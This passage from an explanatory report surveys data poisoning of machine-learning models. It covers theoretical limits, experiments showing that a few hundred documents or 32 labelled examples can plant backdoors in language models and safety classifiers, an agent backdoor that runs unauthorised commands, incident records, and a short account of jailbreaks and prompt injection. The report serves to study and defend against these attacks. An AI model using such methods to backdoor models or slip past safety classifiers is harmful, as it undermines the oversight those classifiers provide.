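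A backdoor also has to survive further training. According to Wang and colleagues, the success rates of many earlier backdoors drop sharply, often to near zero, when the operator continues training the network on a small set of clean examples. They report that after this training, their own attack's success rate was 50 to 85 percentage points higher than those of the strongest alternatives. Wang and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, using the default settings for the rival attacks, so the result needs an independent check like the one Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the earlier methods.

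## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training set or a fixed number of poisoned examples seems to depend on the attacker's goal. Damage to overall accuracy depends mainly on the share, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned examples as the set grows. A backdoor may need only a roughly fixed number.

### The limit on overall accuracy

The classic result about shares comes from Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example has a probability β of being malicious. The attacker can make a malicious example anything at all, knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner wants to misclassify less than a fraction ε of the examples in each class. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this if

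$$\beta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, which is one example in 21.

A spam filter can illustrate the proof. Suppose that 95% of spam is obvious and the other 5% is either all invoices or all parcel notices, but the learner isn't told which. Whichever of the two isn't spam makes up 5% of legitimate mail. If invoices are spam, the attacker adds one parcel notice, labelled as spam, to every 20 genuine spam messages. Out of every 21 messages labelled as spam, 19 are then obvious, one is an invoice and one is a parcel notice. If parcel notices are spam, the attacker adds an invoice instead, which produces the same mixture. The attacker does the same to the legitimate mail. The learner can then only guess which kind is spam, and a wrong guess misclassifies 5% of each class. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

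The attacker in this proof needs false labels, as Mahloujifar et al. (2018) point out, so the result doesn't directly apply to clean-label attacks. It also depends on the errors being chosen maliciously rather than at random. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites well-known results that many efficient algorithms can reach arbitrarily high accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the fraction flipped is clearly below one half. That fits the small losses that Khan and Abusager measured after flipping labels at random.

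Below the limit, a learner can do reasonably well. For the finite classes of rules that they studied, Kearns and Li showed that an exhaustive search over a large enough sample achieves an error below ε if β is less than ε/4, although the search may take impractically long. With 1% malicious examples, the best error that anyone can guarantee therefore lies between about 1% and 4%. Getting close to the limit is expensive. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner facing a malicious rate that is Δ below the limit needs a number of examples of the order of

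$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

where d measures how complicated the class of rules is. Reducing Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10.

All these results concern error averaged over ordinary inputs, so they are little guide to a single planted error. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, getting every such input wrong adds only 0.0001 percentage points to a classifier's error. Kearns and Li remark that a learner can "ignore" very rare examples for this reason. That is sensible if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker with a backdoor will send the rare input on purpose. A classifier can meet a 5% error guarantee and still fail on every input with the trigger, and the attacker may need far less than 4.8% of the training set to cause this failure.

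### Shares and numbers in image and malware studies

The table converts the poisoning rates from some of the experiments described earlier into numbers of examples.

| Experiment | Training set | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision on a frozen network (Shafahi and colleagues) | 1,801 | 0.06% | 1 |
| White-square backdoor (Khan and Abusager) | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
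| Label-only backdoor (Dey and Islam) | 50,000 | 3% | 1,500 |
| Backdoor in a Windows malware detector (Severi and colleagues) | 600,000 | 1% | 6,000 |
| Gradient matching on ImageNet (Geiping and colleagues) | Over 1 million | 0.05% | Over 500 |
| Targeted attack on CLIP (Carlini and colleagues) | About 408 million | 0.00025% | 1,000 |

Excluding feature collision, the poisoned share of the training set differs between attacks by a factor of 20,000, while the number of poisoned examples differs by a factor of only 15. This suggests that the number may matter more than the share, but the attacks are too different for a proper comparison, and the researchers generally chose an amount that worked instead of looking for the smallest one. When they did vary the poisoning rate, they usually kept the training set the same size, so the share and the number rose together. To separate their effects,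 a researcher has to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary the amount of clean data.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and its research encouraged the organisers of Poison Fountain. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so larger models also saw more clean data. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data in each set-up and repeated every combination with three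 random seeds, which made 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of what it wrote. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

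The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. An attacker who buys expired domains or times edits to Wikipedia could much more realistically plant a few hundred.

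The researchers also tried a less destructive backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and continued its training with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, the attack had similar success rates whatever the poisoning rate. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor, but they didn't test this directly.

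### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they also used to plant the German backdoor. That backdoor reached an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

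The number wasn't perfectly constant. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the size of the training set and m the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

Solving for m gives

$$m \approx \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/S)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

where S is the success rate that the attacker wants. Because of the double logarithm, m grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, it rises from about 32 to about 37 as the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The formula is a better guide to the trend than to the actual numbers, since the experiments needed at least 50 examples. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas might fit equally well.

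Other details of training mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers made the learning rate 16 times higher, so that each step changed the weights more. The order of the examples also mattered in the Llama experiments. Poisoned examples had little lasting effect when they all came at the start of fine-tuning, because training on enough clean examples afterwards removed the backdoor.

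A backdoor planted early in training may not survive until the model is released. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. The backdoor almost disappeared when the researchers then trained the model on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5. Developers of real models use longer and more varied safety training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive.

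The experiments also don't show whether the same number would work on models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues tested models that generate text, so their results don't show that a classifier would need the same number, or even a constant one.

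### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments support the idea that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that can run commands on a computer so that, under a certain condition, it would also run an unauthorised one. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. The backdoor never worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the training set, and it often worked with 1,000 or more. Success near the threshold was partly luck, as four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

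The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models ran the extra command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. So an attacker who adds too much poison risks exposing the backdoor. This study is a weaker test than Souly and colleagues' of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, because its clean data varied only by a factor of four, compared with 100 in theirs.

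As few as 25 poisoned examples can be enough. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), that many gave a 100% success rate on one small Qwen model, but did so in only two of three runs on a small Llama model. The difference between 25 and 750 examples may come from the task, the model or the training settings, so 250 shouldn't be read as a general threshold.

Larger models don't seem to be safer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attack success rates that rose steadily as models grew from 600 million to 4 billion parameters. The researchers expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. Their backdoor produced a fixed piece of text, so the experiment doesn't cover an attack that adapts its output to the situation.

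An attacker may need very few poisoned examples to preserve an existing backdoor. In *GARD* (2026), researchers repaired a backdoored image model with 20,000 clean pictures, 20 from each class, which cut the attack success rate to 0.82%. When they included one poisoned picture in the repair set, the rate was 19.03%, and with two it was 68.68%. These figures don't measure how many poisoned pictures it would take to plant the backdoor in a clean model.

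For general damage, the share remains the natural measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the poisoning rate ε to the relative increase in a language model's perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here C and a are constants fitted to the experiments, and ε is the share of corrupted tokens, not the error rate in Kearns and Li's theorem. If a were 1, doubling the share would double the damage. The fitted curve shifted during training, so it isn't a universal law. The researchers also didn't measure backdoors. But the result is consistent with the view that an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to compete with all the clean data.

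### A direct test on safety classifiers

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on classifiers built from language models. A constitutional classifier screens a chatbot's traffic for material that a written set of rules prohibits. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open language model, to recognise harmful questions about biology. They poisoned the fine-tuning data by adding harmful questions that contained a trigger phrase and were labelled "harmless".

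One experiment used training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples, and repeated each combination three times. With 32 poisoned examples, which is 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest, the trigger got nearly all harmful questions past the classifier at every size. The range of sizes is narrow, but if the attack had needed a constant share of the data, the largest set would have required about four times as many poisoned examples as the smallest.

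Bowers and colleagues also tested a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of Anthropic's internal datasets. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 test questions, and with 128 it worked on all of them. They ran each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Their trigger phrase sounded like an instruction not to flag the text, and a meaningless phrase might need a different number of poisoned examples.

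This is the most direct evidence that a small number of examples can plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, but it applies to an insider who can write both the text and the label. An outsider who can only plant the phrase in correctly labelled harmless text might need more examples, because the rest of the text already predicts the label, so training pushes the classifier less towards relying on the phrase.

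*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data planted a backdoor in two safety classifiers published by Meta, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2. Since the result is for a fixed share of the data, it confirms that such classifiers are vulnerable but doesn't show whether a larger training set would protect them.

### Why the number can stay fixed

A backdoor can need a fixed number of examples because clean data rarely contain the trigger. Suppose m poisoned examples pair the trigger with the attacker's label, and k clean examples contain the trigger with a different label. Among all the training examples with the trigger, the share that supports the attacker is

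$$\frac{m}{m+k}$$

Clean examples without the trigger don't appear in this fraction. If the trigger is a random string that nobody else uses, k, the number of clean examples containing it, stays at 0 however much clean data the operator adds. If the trigger occurs in one clean example in a million, k is about 1 in a set of a million and about 100 in a set of a hundred million. To make up 90% of the examples containing the trigger, an attacker would then need about 9 poisoned examples in the smaller set and 900 in the larger. The number of poisoned examples needed should therefore stay constant for an unused trigger but grow in proportion to the dataset for one that occurs naturally.

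SpamBayes behaves this way, so the same 100 attack messages shifted a rare word's score much more than a common word's.

Bowers and colleagues' results provide some experimental support. In one version, they matched every poisoned example with a correctly labelled harmful question containing a phrase slightly different from the trigger phrase. The backdoor then needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32. The extra examples contradicted any rule that also covered similar phrases, so the classifier had to learn the exact trigger phrase. This shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on more than the size of the training set, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contrary evidence, because an exact phrase is also harder to learn.

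The argument about evidence doesn't explain why an attack needs 32 or 250 examples instead of one. A network learns in small steps, and a single example may change it too little for the attack to work. The effects of the learning rate and of putting many poisoned examples in one batch are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

For simpler models, theory can go further. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough. For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction in the space of features and places one example far out along it. Let n be the number of clean examples, R the greatest length of any of them (its distance from the origin), and C the weight that the learner gives to training errors. Let τ be an upper limit on how closely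 any clean example lines up with the chosen direction, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. The attack works with high probability if the length r of the poisoned example satisfies

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

With n = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and R = C = 1, r has to be about 1,000, so the poisoned example must be about a thousand times as long as any clean one. A basic check on the range of inputs would reject it. In tests on real datasets, much shorter examples were enough, but Peinemann and colleagues didn't study whether a defender could spot them. As τ approaches 0, the required length approaches 1/√C, which doesn't depend on n. This limit corresponds to a trigger that never occurs in clean data. Peinemann and colleagues prove a similar result for some neural networks under further assumptions.

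Earlier theory doesn't always give such small numbers. Peinemann and colleagues describe a result for linear classifiers in which the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but grows with the number of features and can be very large. Other bounds are useful only if the attacker controls a substantial share of the data. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, covered in a later section, concerns how much poison the best possible learner could withstand, rather than an ordinary one.

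The 250 documents and the 32 examples are measurements on particular models, and no theorem here predicts them. It is still a conjecture that the near-constant number extends to large image and malware classifiers. For malware, whether it does probably depends on the trigger. With Severi and colleagues' independent trigger, which few clean files contradict, 6,000 poisoned files might work almost as well among a hundred million files as among 600,000. With their combined trigger, more genuine files would match as the training set grew, so the attacker would probably need more poisoned files. Their experiments didn't vary the size of the training set, so they can't test either prediction.

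## What surveys and incident records show

In 2011, Huang and colleagues remarked that known attacks on spam filters tended to be exploratory. Their judgement covered one kind of classifier and only the attacks people knew about. Researchers have since questioned practitioners and collected incidents, but many of their figures measure how much people worry about an attack, or exposure (how many systems give an attacker the necessary access), rather than how often attacks happen.

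### What practitioners worry about

Practitioners seem to worry more about poisoning than about evasion. Poisoning was the largest concern among the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed for a 2020 paper. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, using an anonymous questionnaire of 139 practitioners. They first asked about the most pressing security challenges in participants' daily work, without mentioning any particular attack. Participants mentioned poisoning seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once, while conventional security problems such as access control came up 35 times.

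The researchers then described several attacks without naming them and asked how relevant each one was. Poisoning again caused the most concern. Participants who thought it relevant mentioned wrong decisions, financial loss and bias, so they may have been considering an attack's potential damage as well as its likelihood.

The survey participants' answers are a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between having seen someone circumvent an AI system at work and being worried about any of the attacks. Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more worried than the rest. This suggests fear of poisoning comes partly from reading about it, though people who know more may also judge the risk better.

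The questionnaire also included a made-up attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. A few also misunderstood the real attacks. Five of those who dismissed evasion gave reasons about training data, which evasion attacks don't alter.

### What practitioners have encountered

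The same questionnaire provides one of the few direct comparisons of how often the two kinds of attack happen. Of the 139 participants, 24 said they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, and eight of those had seen more than four. The researchers asked for a brief description and sorted the answers.

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
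| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Most of the five reports in the first two rows are weak evidence. One evasion report concerned users who sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. The other two concerned image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One poisoning report gave no detail beyond systems "being retrained to provide false outputs".

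The other poisoning report is the clearest of the five. Employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort, harming the models". Sabotage is data poisoning if the developer trains on the wrong labels, but stalling only delays the work. The participant didn't say how much of each took place.

Taken at face value, poisoning made up two of the five attacks, or 40%. But a sample of five allows a very wide range of true shares. Suppose that each report is an independent draw from all such attacks, and that a proportion p of them are poisoning. The probability that exactly k of n reports describe poisoning is then

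$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With two poisoning reports out of five, the standard exact 95% confidence interval for the share of attacks that are poisoning runs from about 5% to about 85%. The interval excludes any share that would give less than a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more poisoning reports, or less than a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. It includes 10%, for example, because five reports would then contain at least two poisoning cases about 8% of the time. It also includes 80%, because five reports would then contain no more than two about 6% of the time.

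The survey therefore can't show which kind of attack is more common. Poisoning could be rare, or it could account for most attacks. A fairly small sample could be enough to answer the question. If five of 20 independent, well-described attacks were poisoning, the interval would run from about 9% to 49%, just enough to show that poisoning was in the minority.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for uncertainty about how the reports were classified. If all nine unclassifiable answers described evasion, poisoning's share would fall to 2 in 14, or 14%. If they all described poisoning, it would rise to 11 in 14, or 79%. Excluding the two doubted evasion reports and the vague poisoning report would leave one report of each type.

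Other answers in the questionnaire would change the count too. One participant had seen users test different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam classifiers, then share what they found to help others get past them. This is an exploratory attack, but it isn't among the five because the participant mentioned it under a later question about privacy attacks. Adding it would make the split four to two, with an interval from about 4% to 78%.

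Two participants brought up poisoning again in later answers, but neither described an attack by a real adversary. One described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware had distorted a detector's training data and made the new version worse than the old one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter. The other had seen both poisoning and evasion in a penetration test, where a company hires people to attack its systems.

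Each of the five reports is one participant's description, so a spammer's thousand attempts and a single act of sabotage would each count once. The results are therefore closer to the share of practitioners who have noticed an attack than to the share of attacks. Of the participants, 2.2% described evasion and 1.4% described poisoning, a difference of one person.

The participants weren't a random sample either. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and online communities, and 69% of the participants' organisations were in the United States or Europe. As many as 35 participants were academics without industry experience, so Grosse and colleagues think they may have underestimated how often attacks occur. Any underestimate may differ between poisoning and evasion.

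### Which systems outsiders can reach

Many participants who thought an attack irrelevant said the attacker would have no access. Fourteen gave this reason for dismissing poisoning, and 11 for dismissing evasion. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) measured such access directly in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who worked with AI models or the data for them what anyone outside the company and its clients could read or change.

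| What a third party could reach | Attack it allows | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Poisoning | 6.6% |
| The training data and the deployed model's inputs | Backdoor with a trigger | 4.7% |
| The deployed model's inputs and its parameters | White-box evasion | 4.1% |
| The deployed model's inputs, with no need for its parameters | Black-box evasion | 34.6% |

Black-box evasion was therefore possible in about seven times as many cases as a backdoor planted directly in the training data. The researchers put the survey's margin of error at around six percentage points, too small to explain the difference. The percentages are of all participants, including some who skipped questions, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

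The figure for evasion overstates what some attacks could achieve. Of the 11 black-box evasion methods the researchers compared, eight needed 100 to 1,000 queries to the model. Only about 29% of participants said outsiders could send at least 100. Around 16% allowed some queries but fewer than 100, which might be enough for a spammer who tries a few spellings but not for most published methods.

The 6.6% figure probably understates exposure to poisoning by more. It covers only third parties, so it leaves out employees, and the clearest case in the 2022 survey involved people paid to label the data. It may also miss systems that learn from users, because an operator might reasonably say that outsiders can't access its training data even though every "not spam" report adds to it.

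Outsiders can also poison training data through public sources. Of the 271 participants, 30.3% said that none of their training data came from public sources and 20.7% didn't answer, which leaves as many as 49% who used at least some public data. Grosse and colleagues calculate that if an attacker could alter everything the participants took from public sources, an attack requiring control of 5% of the training data could affect 40.6% of them.

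Restricting access to the finished dataset doesn't remove this risk. Many participants who said outsiders couldn't access their training data still took some of it from public sources. Of those who reported where their data came from, 47.1% used no public data, 6.6% took between 1% and 5% of their data from public sources, and 17.4% took more than half.

The 40.6% is similar to the 34.6% for black-box evasion, so the apparent gap in exposure depends heavily on whether indirect access counts. But query access is easier to exploit. Someone who can query a model can start testing inputs straight away, whereas someone who wants to poison public data has to find out which sources the developer uses, change them before the developer collects them, and get the changes past any filtering. Some public sources, such as official statistics, may be much harder to alter than a web page.

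A pipeline can be exposed to poisoning even if an attacker controls only a small share of its training data. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training set, and the other three assumed more. Few survey participants had a share of public data in that range. But a targeted attack or a backdoor can need far less, as the experiments with 250 documents and 32 labelled prompts showed.

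Ready-made models are a third route for attacks because they may already contain a backdoor. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models from outside the company, while 24.3% used no outside models. The 48.1% includes everyone who fine-tuned an outside model, whether or not an attacker could have altered it. Some of these participants are also counted in the figures for public data, so adding the figures would count them twice.

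### What incident databases can count

Incident databases contain far more cases than surveys. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists nine collections with their sizes as of July 2026. The largest, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has more than 16,600 entries. But most of the collections include problems that involve no attacker, such as unethical uses of AI, and some include deepfakes and other harmful uses in which AI is the tool rather than the target.

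The AI Incident Database is a public collection to which journalists, researchers and others contribute. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) used 1,130 incidents from it, covering the period up to December 2024. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a total of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. These totals combine failures, misuse and attacks, so the increase isn't evidence that poisoning or evasion has become more common. The number of reports is even less useful, because one widely covered incident can produce many of them.

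To compare causative and exploratory attacks, someone would have to read the entries and classify them. Bieringer and colleagues tested how consistently people can do this with a detailed set of questions. Three researchers each described five incidents, and the team compared their answers using the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two people both chose divided by the number either of them chose. The average was 0.71, which the team considers good agreement. Agreement between ChatGPT and the human answers was only around 0.55. An automatic count of thousands of entries could therefore contain many errors, though the test covered all the questions together, not just the type of attack.

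The results also depend on how an incident is defined. Bieringer and colleagues count an AI security incident only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, for example to people, property or legal rights. Under this definition, the four campaigns against Gmail's spam filter would count only if they had worked and caused harm. A spammer's failed messages wouldn't count either, so the definition excludes unsuccessful attempts both to poison training data and to attack finished models, but not necessarily in equal proportion.

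Searching for the word "poisoning" would produce other mistakes. Bieringer and colleagues list "search engine poisoning" and the poisoning of language models as examples of reports that attacks can affect real systems. In search engine poisoning, people plant material for a search engine to find, which changes the results even if the engine never trains on it. For language models, Bieringer and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who poisoned only their own copies of web data. Neither example is a recorded causative attack on a deployed classifier.

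*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller database of 32 security incidents, drawn from earlier reports and newly collected ones. Many of the incidents resulted from failures to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy rather than from direct attacks on AI, so the database can't be used to estimate how common attacks on machine learning are. The summary of the results also doesn't divide the 32 incidents into poisoning and evasion.

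The database may also include incidents from the 2022 survey, so adding its entries to the survey's five could count some incidents twice. Grosse and colleagues say that published incident reports often omit crucial information about the company and its AI system, which makes it hard to investigate the attackers' motives. Sometimes only the motive distinguishes poisoning from careless labelling, or evasion from an ordinary mistake by the classifier.

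More recent industry reports cover different topics. The security organisation OWASP (2025) published a round-up of generative AI incidents and exploits for the second quarter of 2025, which it says isn't exhaustive. The list includes both documented exploits and research that uncovered vulnerabilities, so the number of entries partly reflects what researchers chose to study.

Anthropic published an analysis of misuse in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts to find out how attackers use AI in cyber operations. These attackers used a language model against other targets. Some may have worded their requests to get past a safety classifier, which would be evasion, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many did. Someone who had poisoned a classifier's training data might not appear in such a study, because they might never have used the company's chatbot.

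### MITRE's case studies

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is easier to use because each case study describes an attack step by step. It is also small. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 case studies in October 2025, and Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, reports that a project with industry has since added more. The catalogue includes both attacks by real adversaries and demonstrations. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, a third-party copy of the data, labels cases as incidents or exercises. For example, it labels the replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model by Brown University researchers as an exercise.

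The *Case Studies Page*, an early version of the catalogue, contains 11 cases, and only the ones about Tay and VirusTotal have "poisoning" in their titles. The table below sorts all 11 by type of attack and by who carried it out.

| | Researchers or companies testing systems | Real adversaries or hostile users |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | None | 2: Tay, VirusTotal |
| Exploratory | 6: Proofpoint's email filter, a Microsoft Azure service, Microsoft's Edge AI, MITRE's test of face identification, three translation services (one case), Cylance's malware detector | 1: the hijacked camera in a face-recognition fraud |
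| Neither | 2: a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, the GPT-2 replication | None |

Across all cases, exploratory attacks, which target finished models, outnumber causative attacks, which corrupt training data, by seven to two. Among attacks by real adversaries and hostile users, causative ones are twice as common as exploratory ones. The first ratio mostly reflects what security researchers chose to test. They can evade a company's product by sending it inputs, but to poison it they would have to corrupt the training data of a system that other people depend on.

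The second ratio is no more reliable. It relies on three cases and on the catalogue's description of two of them, Tay and VirusTotal, as poisoning. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* and *VirusTotal Poisoning* are both labelled "incident", but that label doesn't establish what happened to a model. Neither is a confirmed causative attack on a classifier, so a strict count would have no causative attacks and one exploratory attack.

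In the exploratory case, attackers targeted a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, and MITRE (2023) puts the losses at more than $77 million. They took over the camera feed and fed the system a prepared video, so that it accepted them as somebody else. This counts as exploratory because they changed only the input to the finished system. It's less clear that they fooled the part that compares faces. If the video showed the right person's face, that part may have made a correct match, and the failure would lie in the check that a live person was present.

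Later entries are no easier to count. PromptRiskDB labels a December 2022 case involving PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, as an incident by an unknown attacker. Someone published a malicious package that developers installed along with the library. The package stole information from their computers, so this was a conventional software supply chain attack, much like the malware in the Hugging Face repository. Counting every AI supply chain compromise as poisoning would make causative attacks look more common than they are.

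MITRE has also added a rating called technique maturity. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The rating helps separate laboratory work from practice, but it doesn't measure frequency, so a technique used once gets the same rating as one that spammers use every day. The rating for poisoning also depends on whether cases such as VirusTotal qualify.

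### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

With language models, the result depends even more on how attacks are categorized. Anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and a single user may make many attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so the model follows them instead of its user's. Both attacks change the inputs to a finished model, so one might count them all as exploratory.

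A narrower rule makes more sense for comparing attacks on classifiers. A jailbreak or prompt injection counts as an exploratory attack on a classifier if a classifier screened the text and wrongly passed it as harmless. If no classifier was involved, it is an attack on a generative model and belongs in a separate count. Either attack is causative only if it works through later training.

This rule also excludes some attacks with "poisoning" in their names from the causative total. In October 2025, MITRE added a technique called AI Agent Context Poisoning, with versions that target a conversation thread or the memory of an agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks, for example by using other software). No model trains on the planted text, so anyone who counted causative attacks by searching the catalogue for "poisoning" would wrongly include this technique.

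Applying the rule doesn't change the two small counts that are available by type, because neither includes jailbreaks or prompt injection. The 2022 survey had three evasion reports and two poisoning reports. In the 11 early MITRE cases, the ratio of evasion to poisoning is seven to two with the demonstrations and one to two without them. Both sources largely predate the widespread use of chatbots.

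The effect on a current record could be much larger. Suppose a database contained two poisoning attacks, three evasions of conventional classifiers and 15 jailbreaks, five of which got past a safety classifier. Poisoning would make up 10% of the total if the analyst counted every jailbreak, 20% if only those five counted, and 40% if none did. Readers can't easily interpret a report that exploratory attacks are ten times as common as causative ones unless they know which jailbreaks were counted.

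## Why exploratory attacks may be commoner, and why the records may mislead

Even a count with consistent rules includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Exploratory attacks are plausibly more common than causative ones because many attackers can get past a classifier with little effort, without touching its training data. But causative attacks are probably also harder to notice and prove, so a small number of reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

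### What an attacker would compare

Grosse and colleagues reasoned in their 2023 survey that attackers act only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Suppose an attacker gains v from each harmful input that a classifier lets through. An attacker who uses evasion can send n_E inputs before the operator blocks the method, and a share a_E of them gets through. Access and effort cost c_E. The operator discovers the attack with probability r_E, in which case the attacker loses L_E, for example through closed accounts.

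Poisoning involves two more quantities. The planted error reaches the deployed classifier and survives there with probability s, and only a fraction w of the value remains after the attacker has waited for the next retraining. With the subscript P for poisoning, it is the more profitable choice if

$$w\,s\,n_P\,a_P\,v - c_P - r_P L_P \;>\; n_E\,a_E\,v - c_E - r_E L_E$$

The left side must also be positive, or the attacker would do better not to attack at all. For an attacker who has no way to alter the training data, c_P is effectively infinite.

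The table works through two cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Phisher, evasion | Phisher, poisoning | Malware group, evasion | Malware group, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs sent (n) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that gets through (a) | 30% | 90% | 2% | 60% |
| Gain from each (v) | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Chance that the planted error survives (s) | – | 20% | – | 20% |
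| Value left after waiting (w) | – | 50% | – | 80% |
| Access and effort (c) | $500 | $3,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from discovery (rL) | $0 | $200 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Expected profit | $5,500 | −$1,400 | $3,500 | $7,700 |

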